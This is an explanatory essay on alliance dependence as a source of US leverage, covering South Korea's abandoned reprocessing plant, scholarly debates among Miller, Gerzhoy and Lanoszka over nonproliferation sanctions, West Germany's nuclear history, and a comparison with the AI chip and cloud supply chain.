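# Alliance dependence as a source of US leverage, from nuclear weapons to AI

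## What leverage over an ally means, and how bombs and AI are supplied

In September 1975 the American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that would extract plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. The acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused, and Sneider replied that Seoul was risking an American loan for its second US-built power reactor, and perhaps later American help for its nuclear energy program. In January 1976 President Park Chung-hee's government decided to give up the plant.

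Burr (2017) published the declassified cables behind this exchange in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. International relations scholars often cite the exchange when they study what a state gains when others rely on it for protection or supplies. Scholars of nuclear history argue that American threats and sanctions stopped weapons programs mainly in states that relied on American protection, money or technology, and did little against isolated adversaries. They disagree about the mechanism. Nicholas Miller stresses sanctions, while Gene Gerzhoy stresses threats to end an alliance. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, puts more weight on economic and technological dependence, and doubts that American pressure achieved as much as the other two think. The same question now comes up over artificial intelligence, because much of the world buys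 chips, rents data centers and uses AI models from American companies.

### Dependence and leverage

Dependence is how much a state would lose if the United States withdrew protection, trade, finance or technology, after allowing for substitutes. Heavy imports alone do not establish dependence. Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and Interdependence*, imagine two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum. A price rise hurts both at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other keeps losing more. Keohane and Nye call the early loss "sensitivity" and the loss that remains after a country changes its policies "vulnerability". Vulnerability matters more in a dispute between governments, since a country that can adapt with little loss can wait out a threat.

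*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) finds this idea in a seventeenth-century phrase about depending on foreign countries for hemp, and a more exact version in the work of the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman observed that what a country gains from trade is what it would lose if the trade stopped. A partner that benefits greatly from an American supply would therefore lose a great deal if that supply stopped.

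Leverage is the ability to change another state's choice by threatening to withhold something it needs, or by offering to supply it. Dependence makes leverage possible but does not guarantee it. Keohane and Nye warn that "a lot is often lost in the translation" from resources to results. The weaker side may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more for it, as North Vietnam was. The stronger government may be divided. The target may also retaliate. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an economic embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

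Carrying out a threat can also hurt the side that made it. Baldwin retells the writer Norman Angell's story of two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Leverage therefore depends on the gap between the two sides' losses. In the grain trade of the early 1970s, both Washington and Moscow stood to lose from a cutoff, but Keohane and Nye judge that the Americans had the advantage because they could store their grain or give more of it away as food aid. The basic Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

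A threat must also come with an assurance that an ally which complies will keep its protection or supply. An ally that expects to lose its protection or its loan whatever it does has no reason to comply. In a mid-January cable from Seoul, *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), the US embassy reported that the South Koreans had come a long way toward reversing themselves but still wanted assurances of positive American action.

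A state can depend on others militarily (for troops, weapons and promises to fight), economically (for trade, credit and aid) and technologically (for equipment, materials and know-how that few others sell). South Korea in the 1970s depended on the United States in all three ways. Lanoszka notes that the United States accounted for most of the country's trade and debt, that American reactors suited its needs best, and that those reactors ran on a kind of uranium fuel for which the United States was by far the dominant supplier outside the Soviet Union and China. The consequences of a cutoff for Washington depend on what it withholds. Refusing a reactor loan loses a sale, while withdrawing troops may invite the attack they were there to prevent.

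### Security guarantees and the two fears

A security guarantee is a commitment to defend another state, possibly with nuclear weapons. Specialists call the nuclear part "extended deterrence", and journalists usually call it the "nuclear umbrella". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) counts over 30 allies and partners that US policy has sought to cover this way. Part of the purpose is to remove their reason for building their own bombs.

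A US promise to defend an ally is hard to make believable, because no court or world government can enforce it and because keeping it might bring nuclear retaliation on American cities. Lanoszka argues that allies therefore judge the promise more by the troops on their soil than by the wording of treaties. Those troops help hold off an invasion, and an attack that kills them makes it difficult for their government to stay out. The French general Ferdinand Foch made a similar point before the First World War when he said that France needed only one British soldier and would make sure he was killed.

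Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), described two competing fears in alliances. Abandonment means that the protector leaves or fails to help. Entrapment means that an ally's quarrel drags a state into a war in which it has little or no stake. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that a weak ally can feel both fears at once because it lacks the means to prevent or escape either, although weak allies are usually assumed to worry about abandonment and strong ones about entrapment. Japan in the late 1950s feared that the American bases on its territory would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China. South Korea also feared entrapment during three nuclear crises between Washington and North Korea after the Cold War, and each step it took to restrain the Americans risked looking disloyal.

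A protector can try to stop an ally from building a bomb by threatening to withdraw troops or end its commitment. This threat is awkward to use because fear of abandonment can be what started the ally's program. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who identifies the Nixon administration's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea as a major catalyst for Park's interest in the bomb.

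Doubts about the nuclear umbrella have recently returned. In June, Creedon (2026) wrote in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that allies were seeking reassurance with an urgency not seen since the Cold War, while American enthusiasm might be waning. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and inspections

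The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is usually getting the material for its core. One of the two industrial routes is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Enrichment plants now normally use fast-spinning centrifuges. The same type of centrifuge can produce both the fuel that most power reactors need, at roughly 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and the material that weapon designers generally want, at about 90 percent.

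While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel chemically and separates out the plutonium. President Gerald Ford's *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) explained that the separated plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or in explosives. Even a small plant can produce enough for bombs. When South Korea's ambassador argued in October 1975 that the French plant was too small for weapons, State Department officials told him that a year of uninterrupted running would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, a point he conceded was "devastating". Burr estimates that this is enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

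Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, so owning a plant for either does not prove that a government wants a bomb. Lanoszka's list of countries that operated such plants between 1945 and 2012 includes Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands, with no weapons program recorded for any of them. But a plant does shorten the time a government would need to build a bomb. Keeping the means to build one later without deciding to do so now is known as nuclear hedging, and American officials once called the condition "nuclear pregnancy".

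The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It accepts five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this promise through a system of inspections called safeguards. Its inspectors use accounting records, seals, cameras and visits to confirm that none of a country's nuclear material has gone missing.

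Safeguards can raise an alarm, but they do not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, and a member can leave the treaty on three months' notice. So even after South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, the United States demanded more than the treaty required and opposed South Korea's planned reprocessing plant. In a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that November, *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) warned that the plant could yield enough plutonium for several bombs a year if Seoul renounced its obligations. In an earlier White House staff memo, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott described a harm that inspectors could not prevent. Once construction began, the neighbors would assume that a weapons program existed, and North Korea would press its own allies for the same capability. When a South Korean official offered to open the plant to American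 inspectors, the State Department's Myron Kratzer replied that the basic concern was the physical presence of a plutonium facility in the country, however good the safeguards.

### The AI supply chain

AI also depends on a scarce input, compute, which is the processing power supplied by specialized chips. Companies use it to run the enormous numbers of calculations over data that produce an AI model, and they need more of it each time a customer uses the finished model. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain for compute into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to inputs such as helium, but five stages are enough to follow the disputes between governments.

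The AI supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints them onto silicon with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the equipment. Other steps rely on tools from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and American ones such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. A stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off is called a chokepoint, and extreme ultraviolet lithography is one because ASML is the only supplier. ASML's machines use American technology, and under the foreign direct product rule, Washington applies its export controls to some foreign-made goods that do.

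Chip factories buy these machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Its main rivals in making them are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. AI processors also need fast memory chips, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of those. The American firm Micron is the third-largest producer.

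The United States is strongest in chip design, which is a separate business from chip manufacturing. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used AI processors but owns no large chip factory, so it sends its designs to TSMC to be made. AMD does the same, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. Huawei leads the Chinese effort to replace these American chips.

Most users rent time on such chips instead of buying them. They rent from cloud companies, which fill data centers with tens of thousands of processors and sell access over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest outside China, where Alibaba and Huawei are among the main providers. An American company may well put its data center in another country, where it is subject to local laws and draws power from the local grid.

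The last part of the AI supply is the models. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to the leading ones and run them on computers they own or rent, so a foreign customer typically has an account rather than a copy of the model. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish models that anyone can download and use as a substitute. No supplier can switch off a downloaded model, though the user still needs compute to run it.

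The stages of AI supply differ in how quickly a cutoff takes effect. Chips keep working after delivery, so an export ban mainly hurts a country's plans to expand. Cloud service and model access can end the same day. The nuclear trade had a similar split, since a supplier could no longer withhold a reactor once it was built but could still withhold the next year's fuel.

Liu and Turobov separate the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its soil. Switzerland has nine positions in the chain through its companies and only one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. They caution that neither link establishes government control by itself. American strength in design, cloud and models comes largely through companies based in the United States, and those companies need factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Washington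 can cut off many other countries, but in places it is bound by the mutual dependence Angell described.

### Five questions for every case

A reactor loan in 1975 and a chip license in 2026 have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who depended on whom, and for what? This means counting substitutes, and looking in both directions, since the protector may need something from the protected.

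2. What did Washington threaten to withhold? The record is often murky. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* has the United States threatening to rupture the alliance with Seoul. Lanoszka found no document containing an unambiguous threat of that kind. The nearest is a British ambassador's note of a conversation in which Sneider described orders to threaten an end to economic aid and the removal of American nuclear weapons from Korea.

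3. What did it demand? Canceling one contract is a narrow request, and an outsider can see whether it has happened. A demand to keep AI computing below some level is much harder to check.

4. What did the partner do? Governments comply, stall, refuse or carry on in secret, sometimes in sequence. South Korea canceled the plant, yet Lanoszka reports violations of its safeguards obligations into the early 1980s.

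5. What else could explain it? Other suppliers may have closed the door. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies together had delivered the "knockout blow". Or the partner may have been bargaining. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes a group of scholars who think that Park was ready to stop for a price and delayed his official decision while he negotiated over compensation. If they are right, Seoul had some leverage of its own.

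## Why dependent states gave up and isolated ones did not: theory and statistics

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did in the three decades or so after that, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller's explanation is that Washington had made its economic and military support conditional on forgoing the bomb, and most countries had too much to lose.

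The record looks much worse for sanctions that the United States imposed on programs already under way, which succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann takes that count from Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which contains four reviews of the book and a reply by Miller. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Any account of American leverage has to explain how sanctions that failed so often once imposed could have kept so many other countries from starting programs.

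### Miller: deterrence before a program starts

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before starting a nuclear program. A government with a lot to lose and good reason to expect punishment never starts one. A government with few American ties starts one anyway, and the United States then sanctions a country that has already accepted that risk. This selection effect distorts the record of sanctions, because the states most vulnerable to them never start programs and only the least vulnerable are sanctioned. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, where judging whether a traffic law works means considering the drivers who kept to the limit as well as the tickets police wrote.

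The argument requires a believable threat and a dependent target. For a long time, the threat was missing. Miller writes in his reply to the roundtable that before 1964 Washington rarely threatened or used sanctions over nuclear weapons, and even considered helping an ally acquire them. American policy changed after China's first test in 1964 and India's in 1974. From the mid-1970s, Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries that took certain steps toward a bomb. These laws made the threat more believable because they made it harder for a president to overlook a friend's program. The United States could also make the threat believable by actually imposing sanctions.

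Miller tested the theory on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. According to the political scientist Andrew Coe's summary of the later book in the roundtable, dependence comes from trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* cites the Correlates of War project's trade data and a Heritage Foundation dataset on US troop deployments, among other sources.

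Miller compares the periods before and after 1976 to test whether dependence made a state less likely to pursue the bomb once the threat had become believable. This helps separate his explanation from a simpler one, that allies held back only because American protection made them feel safe. If the simpler explanation were right, dependence should have restrained them in the 1950s and 1960s too.

Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) reports that dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. It also finds that deterrence by sanctions "largely accounts for" the decline in proliferation over time. In the book, Miller added membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the model and found that both membership and dependence significantly reduced the odds that a country would pursue a bomb.

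Miller built a dataset of the sanctions Washington imposed and found that they mostly failed, as the theory predicts. South Korea and Taiwan are the exceptions he studied most closely in the article. Both depended heavily on the United States, and both had started their nuclear weapons programs before Congress passed its sanctions laws, when punishment seemed unlikely.

### An illustration with invented numbers

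To see the selection effect, suppose that a government starts a program only if the bomb's value to it, B, exceeds its expected loss from punishment, pD. Here p is the chance of punishment as the government sees it, and D is the loss if punishment comes.

In a simple example, twelve states all value the bomb at 4. Nine depend on the United States and would lose 10 if it punished them. The other three are isolated and would lose only 1.

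| Perceived chance of punishment | Nine dependent states (D = 10) | Three isolated states (D = 1) | Programs started |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | Expected loss 1: all start | Expected loss 0.1: all start | 12 |
| p = 0.5 | Expected loss 5: none start | Expected loss 0.5: all start | 3 |

When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, nine programs disappear. Washington then sanctions the three isolated states, and none of them stops. Someone who studied only the sanctions would find that all three attempts failed. A more believable threat would not have stopped these states, because an isolated state loses only 1 even if punishment is certain, while the bomb is worth 4 to it.

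Suppose one of the nine dependent states misjudges Washington. It thinks p is 0.1, expects to lose 1, and starts. Washington imposes a first round of sanctions and threatens more. The state then revises its estimate of p to 0.5, which raises its expected loss to 5, and it stops. The record now contains one success in four attempts, and that success came from a state that had misjudged Washington.

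In Fuhrmann's account, the real successes came when states underestimated p, as South Korea and Taiwan did, or D. A state can underestimate D if, for example, it expects only American sanctions and then faces sanctions from many countries at once. In the illustration, an isolated state whose loss jumped from 1 to 9 would stop at p = 0.5, since its expected loss would be 4.5. Fuhrmann thinks underestimating D helps explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

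In the illustration, every state has the same B, but real states differ. If American protection made the bomb worth only 0.5 to the nine dependent states, they would stay out even at p = 0.1, where their expected loss is 1. The same nine states would then abstain without a stronger threat, so it matters a great deal whether protected allies wanted the bomb.

### Gerzhoy: the threat to leave

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, challenges the idea that a security guarantee is enough to keep an ally from building a bomb. He counts 27 American clients (weaker states under US protection) during the Cold War and finds that twelve explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, points out that the twelve include South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and West Germany, which hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons. Reassurance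 should have been most likely to work there.

Gerzhoy argues that no client can be fully confident in its protector. Troops can leave, and a later president may not keep an earlier one's promise. A client in a dangerous neighborhood therefore wants both the guarantee and its own bomb in case the guarantee fails. To stop the client from building one, the protector has to both threaten to abandon it and assure it of protection if it complies. Whether this works depends on how much the client relies on the protector militarily.

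Gerzhoy based the theory on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The count of twelve countries is good evidence against relying on reassurance alone. But it includes countries that only explored getting nuclear weapons as well as those that pursued them, and it cannot show why most of them stopped.

Miller admires the article but raises two problems. First, Gerzhoy leaves the assurance vague. He emphasizes troops and consultation on military strategy but doesn't specify how many troops or what sort of consultation. In the West German case, a promise of shared control over nuclear weapons seems to have mattered as well. Second, a client that can foresee the threat should never start a weapons program. It might start anyway because it hopes to keep the program secret or wants something to bargain with. Miller himself suggests that Washington had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until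 the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected such harsh pressure. The two theories fit together, since Gerzhoy describes how a protector can stop an ally that has already started a program and Miller explains why fewer allies started one later.

### Lanoszka: threats that make the problem worse

Lanoszka objects that threatening to leave an ally gives it more reason to seek nuclear weapons. In his account, allies usually start to seek them when they expect or suddenly experience a large, unilateral withdrawal of American troops. The United States then has to repair its guarantee, and threatening to pull out more troops would weaken it further. Its best remaining tool is the ally's need for American trade, money and technology.

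Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives some support to the technological part. He finds that countries with nuclear energy programs are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because such programs attract monitoring and partly because they leave a country more exposed to sanctions. Sanctions can do more harm to a state whose electricity supply depends on imported reactors and fuel.

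The earlier arithmetic makes the disagreement with Gerzhoy more exact. Suppose that a threat of abandonment raises the bomb's value to the ally from 4 to 7, while the harm from losing its protector stays at 10. The ally gives way only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.7. A threat to cut off trade that would do the same harm leaves the bomb's value at 4, so any chance above 0.4 is enough. Threats of abandonment can succeed, but the ally has to think punishment more likely, and a protector with its own reasons to stay may struggle to convince it. Gerzhoy's assurance keeps the bomb's value down, because an ally that trusts it can remove the danger of abandonment by complying. The economic threat is better only if it would do enough harm. If the harm from lost trade were 5 instead of 10, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 0.8.

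Lanoszka also doubts Miller's history. American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, which made any success there less of a warning to other governments. This weakens one of Miller's two sources of credibility but not the other, the laws that Congress passed, because those were public. South Korea and Taiwan also resumed suspect nuclear activities after Washington had pressured them, which is a bigger problem for Miller. Lanoszka concludes that preventing interest in the bomb is easier than eliminating it once it exists, which is consistent with Miller's count of three successes in 22 attempts.

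His figures for the two Cold War blocs suggest that American alliances did not prevent proliferation by themselves. Of roughly thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States, while only China, North Korea and Romania had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO members had considered the bomb, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Europe.

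### Shared enemies and future quarrels

According to Miller's summary, Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue in their 2014 article *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that an ally is unlikely to see a benefit in nuclear weapons if its protector shares all of its serious security threats and can deal with them. An ally has more reason to want its own nuclear weapons if it has an enemy that its protector does not share or cannot handle.

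West Germany is a hard case for Monteiro and Debs's theory. Its only serious threat was the Soviet Union, which plainly threatened the United States too, and the American commitment included hundreds of thousands of troops. Monteiro and Debs agree with Gerzhoy that US coercion stopped the Germans, but Miller argues that their theory cannot explain why Bonn was interested in nuclear weapons at all. Gerzhoy attributes that interest to doubt about the future, since a protector that shares every threat today could still leave in ten years.

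In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that the same loss can affect friends and enemies differently because governments think about future disputes as well as the present one. An enemy that concedes will be weaker in the next dispute and will look easy to coerce, so it may accept heavy losses rather than give in. A friend expects fewer disputes and has less reason to worry about the later effects of conceding. Drezner called this a paradox because governments are most eager to sanction their enemies, who concede least, and most reluctant to sanction their friends, who concede more.

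If Drezner is right, trade and aid only partly explain the contrast between South Korea and North Korea, because South Korea also had less to fear from giving in. Statistics cannot easily separate the two explanations, because most countries that depended heavily on the United States were also its friends. Friendly states with few American ties, or hostile states with many, would be a better test, but there have been few of either.

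### What else changed in the 1970s

Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 is weaker because much else changed at about that time. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began to coordinate their export controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that this restricted the market just as Congress was making American threats more believable. A country may therefore have not started a weapons program because nobody would sell it a plant, rather than because of American threats.

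Miller doubts that export controls do much without sanctions to enforce them, and he asks why they would restrain only America's friends. He writes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several other countries have, even though all of them faced the same group of suppliers. This is a good reply, and Macdonald herself mentions accounts in which the group had little effect until the 1990s.

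The historian Jayita Sarkar argues in her review that American policy looks less effective than Miller claims, because Washington had great difficulty controlling nuclear exports in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the equipment also had civilian uses, and supplier governments wanted the business. Miller answers that European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, and that there has been no clear case of a European government doing so since. This defends American policy as a whole, but it also gives supply controls a larger role than his first reply did. If those exports ended at about the time new programs became rare, the drop in exports may be part of the reason.

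The Non-Proliferation Treaty poses a similar problem because it took effect in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line of 1976. His model accounts for whether each country had joined, but Fuhrmann observes that the treaty's existence may have changed the rules for every country, member or not. A second dividing line at 1970 would overlap so much with the first that a statistical model could hardly separate their effects.

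Miller notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programs between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty was created but before the American sanctions laws were passed. Most of the countries that worried Washington had not ratified the treaty at first. So it was probably not enough on its own to prevent weapons programs, although four countries over six years are limited evidence. The treaty may also have made sanctions easier to justify and harder to escape, in which case the effects of the two partly overlap.

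### The Soviet part

In his review, Coe mainly criticizes Miller for neglecting the Soviet Union. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the two superpowers stopped the spread of the bomb together. In their account, if the United States had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Neither side would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over the newly armed states, so they did better by enforcing a ban on everyone.

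Some of the evidence comes from Miller's own book. President John F. Kennedy worried that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb. President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee on proliferation, which recognized that the United States could prevent it only with Soviet cooperation. Dalton (2026) judges that American efforts, "often in cooperation with the Soviet Union", were remarkably effective, with exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan. Bell et al. (2023) also list work with Moscow on the treaty system, alongside sanctions that deterred countries from starting weapons programs.

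Miller's reply deals mostly with why Washington changed its policy. He credits China's test, while Coe and Vaynman give more weight to France's. That leaves open how much Soviet cooperation contributed to the outcome. Such cooperation could have strengthened American leverage, because clients had more to lose by refusing American terms if they could not easily get the same technology from Moscow. And if Moscow was restraining North Korea or Egypt, their neighbors had less need of a bomb. Soviet restraint also helps explain why so few of Moscow's own allies appear on Lanoszka's list, which American sanctions cannot explain.

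### What trade, aid and troops measure

Apart from these rival causes, the samples are also small. Moving one of the 22 episodes from failure to success would raise the success rate from about 14 to 18 percent. New programs fell from nearly a dozen to two, but the drop would have been much less striking if three or four decisions in the 1980s had gone the other way.

Dependence is also hard to measure. Trade, aid and troops show how much a country receives from the United States, but not how easily it could find substitutes. Troop numbers are ambiguous evidence for Miller's theory. An ally that hosts many American soldiers may give up the bomb because it fears losing them, as Miller expects, or because it feels safe enough not to want one, as the reassurance theory holds. The split at 1976 and Gerzhoy's list of allies that hosted many American troops but still wanted a bomb help distinguish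 these motives, but troop numbers alone don't show which one applied in a particular country.

Sarkar thinks that Miller treats allied dependence as too stable. In the 1970s, after the Bretton Woods currency system ended and the 1973 oil shock hit, Washington needed Western Europe and Japan to help it manage the world economy, so it could not freely punish them over nuclear matters. Miller responds with cases from that decade in which the United States derailed the South Korean and Taiwanese programs and pushed France and West Germany toward stricter export policies. But he concedes that it failed to persuade its allies to end their civilian reprocessing programs. South Korea and Taiwan were much weaker than West Germany or Japan, so both scholars may be right about different allies.

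Sarkar also lists cases in which the United States made exceptions. President Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel after Congress tightened the law in 1978, and American officials tolerated Pakistan's program while they needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. These exceptions matter because the theory depends on what foreign leaders expected. A government that saw Pakistan receive military aid might well have lowered its estimate of p.

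Evidence about those expectations is the weakest part of the case. Macdonald observes that Miller often infers whether a threat was believable from whether the target complied. She suggests that Taiwan may have believed the early American threats but continued its nuclear work because it feared abandonment whether or not it complied, or because it thought it could hide the work. Miller agrees that more documents from inside the target governments would have improved the book, and says that declassification and language limited what he could use.

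His central finding still explains why new programs stopped among America's friends and continued elsewhere, even though the treaty and the export controls applied widely. The claim that sanctions account for most of the decline is harder to accept, because Soviet cooperation, the treaty and tighter export controls also discouraged new programs in the same years.

### How sanctions lose their force

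Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) argues that Washington's misuse of sanctions has damaged US nonproliferation policy, and it recommends more arms control and multilateral cooperation. It cites a 2020 column by the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who warned that the United States relies too heavily on sanctions. Each time the United States cuts a country off, others have a reason to reduce their dependence by looking for different suppliers, banks and markets. As they find them, the next cutoff hurts less. In the illustration, a dependent state facing a 0.5 chance of punishment starts a program once its possible loss drops below 8.

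American withdrawal could also reduce US leverage, even without new sanctions. Macdonald notes that Miller's theory rests on economic and military ties, so a United States that trades less and protects fewer allies has less to threaten them with. Those allies may also want nuclear weapons more.

Miller worries more about whether Washington lifts sanctions than about how often it uses them. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), his commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Washington has undermined its own assurances. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, but crippling sanctions stayed in place. Libya gave up its programs in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later Washington backed the NATO air campaign that overthrew its leader, Muammar Qaddafi.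 Miller also cites the broken agreements with North Korea and Iran.

Adding one term to the illustration shows how much this can matter. Let q be the chance that Washington punishes a state that has no weapons program. Starting a program then raises the risk of punishment by only p − q, so a state starts if B > (p − q)D. With p at 0.5 and q at zero, the nine dependent states expect to lose an extra 5 by starting, so they do not start. If q rises to 0.2 while p stays at 0.5, the extra loss falls to 3, which is less than the bomb is worth, and all nine start.

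Coe argues that rewards should work as well as sanctions if they are generous and believable. In Coe's view, they failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their nuclear weapons programs. Miller replies that he never claimed rewards were generally less effective, and that a stronger formal alliance might have worked with Pakistan.

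Most of Miller's remedies are meant to make sanctions relief dependable. He suggests giving Congress an early chance to vote a nuclear deal down, so that a later Congress or president is less likely to undo it. Export credits could help trade resume quickly once sanctions end. He also wants Washington to put the nuclear dispute ahead of its other quarrels with a country, even if that means lifting some sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons.

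## West Germany: threats to withdraw protection, 1954 to 1969

Gerzhoy built his theory of alliance coercion on West Germany, which relied on American protection for its survival. It bordered two communist states and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion alone. Lanoszka counts six American divisions there in the early 1960s. Miller notes that the United States also kept nuclear weapons in the country and, under a NATO stockpile plan, gave West German troops physical access to them. George McGhee, the American ambassador, called West Germany "Actually the Third Largest Nuclear Country in the World", according to the National Security Archive. But the United States owned the weapons, and West Germany had almost no say in how NATO would use them.

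West Germany could also resist American threats to some extent. A US withdrawal would have exposed the rest of Western Europe, and by the 1960s West Germany was rich and technically advanced. US intelligence estimated in 1966 that it could produce enough material for a nuclear weapon within two years.

### The pledge of 1954

Washington threatened to leave Europe in a dispute with France before West Germany had joined NATO. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted the Europeans to defend themselves through the European Defense Community, a treaty to combine the forces of France, West Germany and their neighbors. In December 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the treaty's failure "would compel an agonizing reappraisal of basic United States policy". The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, but the United States kept its forces in Europe.

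Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019), in *The Shadow of Exit from NATO*, argue that Dulles was not bluffing and that his warning helped persuade Britain to commit forces to the continent. The threat failed with France partly because it came without an assurance that American troops would stay if France complied. French leaders suspected, correctly, that Eisenhower meant to bring the troops home if the treaty succeeded, so they could have lost American protection either way. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive US administrations tried and failed to withdraw from Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War.

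The allies then agreed to bring West Germany into NATO. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons on West German territory. His government wanted sovereignty and an army, and the allies could offer both. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) calls the promise a precondition for joining NATO and rearming.

The pledge did not prevent West Germany from helping to build a bomb in another country, and Adenauer thought it could lapse. When President John F. Kennedy asked him in November 1961 whether he still stood by it, he said yes, but only so long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He added that Dulles had accepted this condition. Lanoszka reports that a 1962 American government study could not confirm Adenauer's claim.

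### Talks with France and Italy

In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, wanted to cut the army by a third. The administration tried to dispel the rumor, but Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. In a letter that autumn he predicted that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he moved Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, to the defense ministry. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. The work would take place outside West Germany, so it did not technically break the 1954 pledge.

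American officials knew the three governments were working on something but were unsure how far it involved nuclear weapons. Washington does not seem to have threatened anyone over it. Eisenhower had no objection to a West German bomb, on the grounds of "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, an introduction to declassified documents from 1954 to 1964. Charles de Gaulle canceled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

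Lanoszka's theory fits this episode well, because West Germany feared losing American troops before it sought a bomb. He also rejects a rise in the Soviet threat as the cause, since relations between Bonn and Moscow had been improving. But Adenauer had other motives. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties, and Britain already had the bomb, which made having one a matter of status within the alliance.

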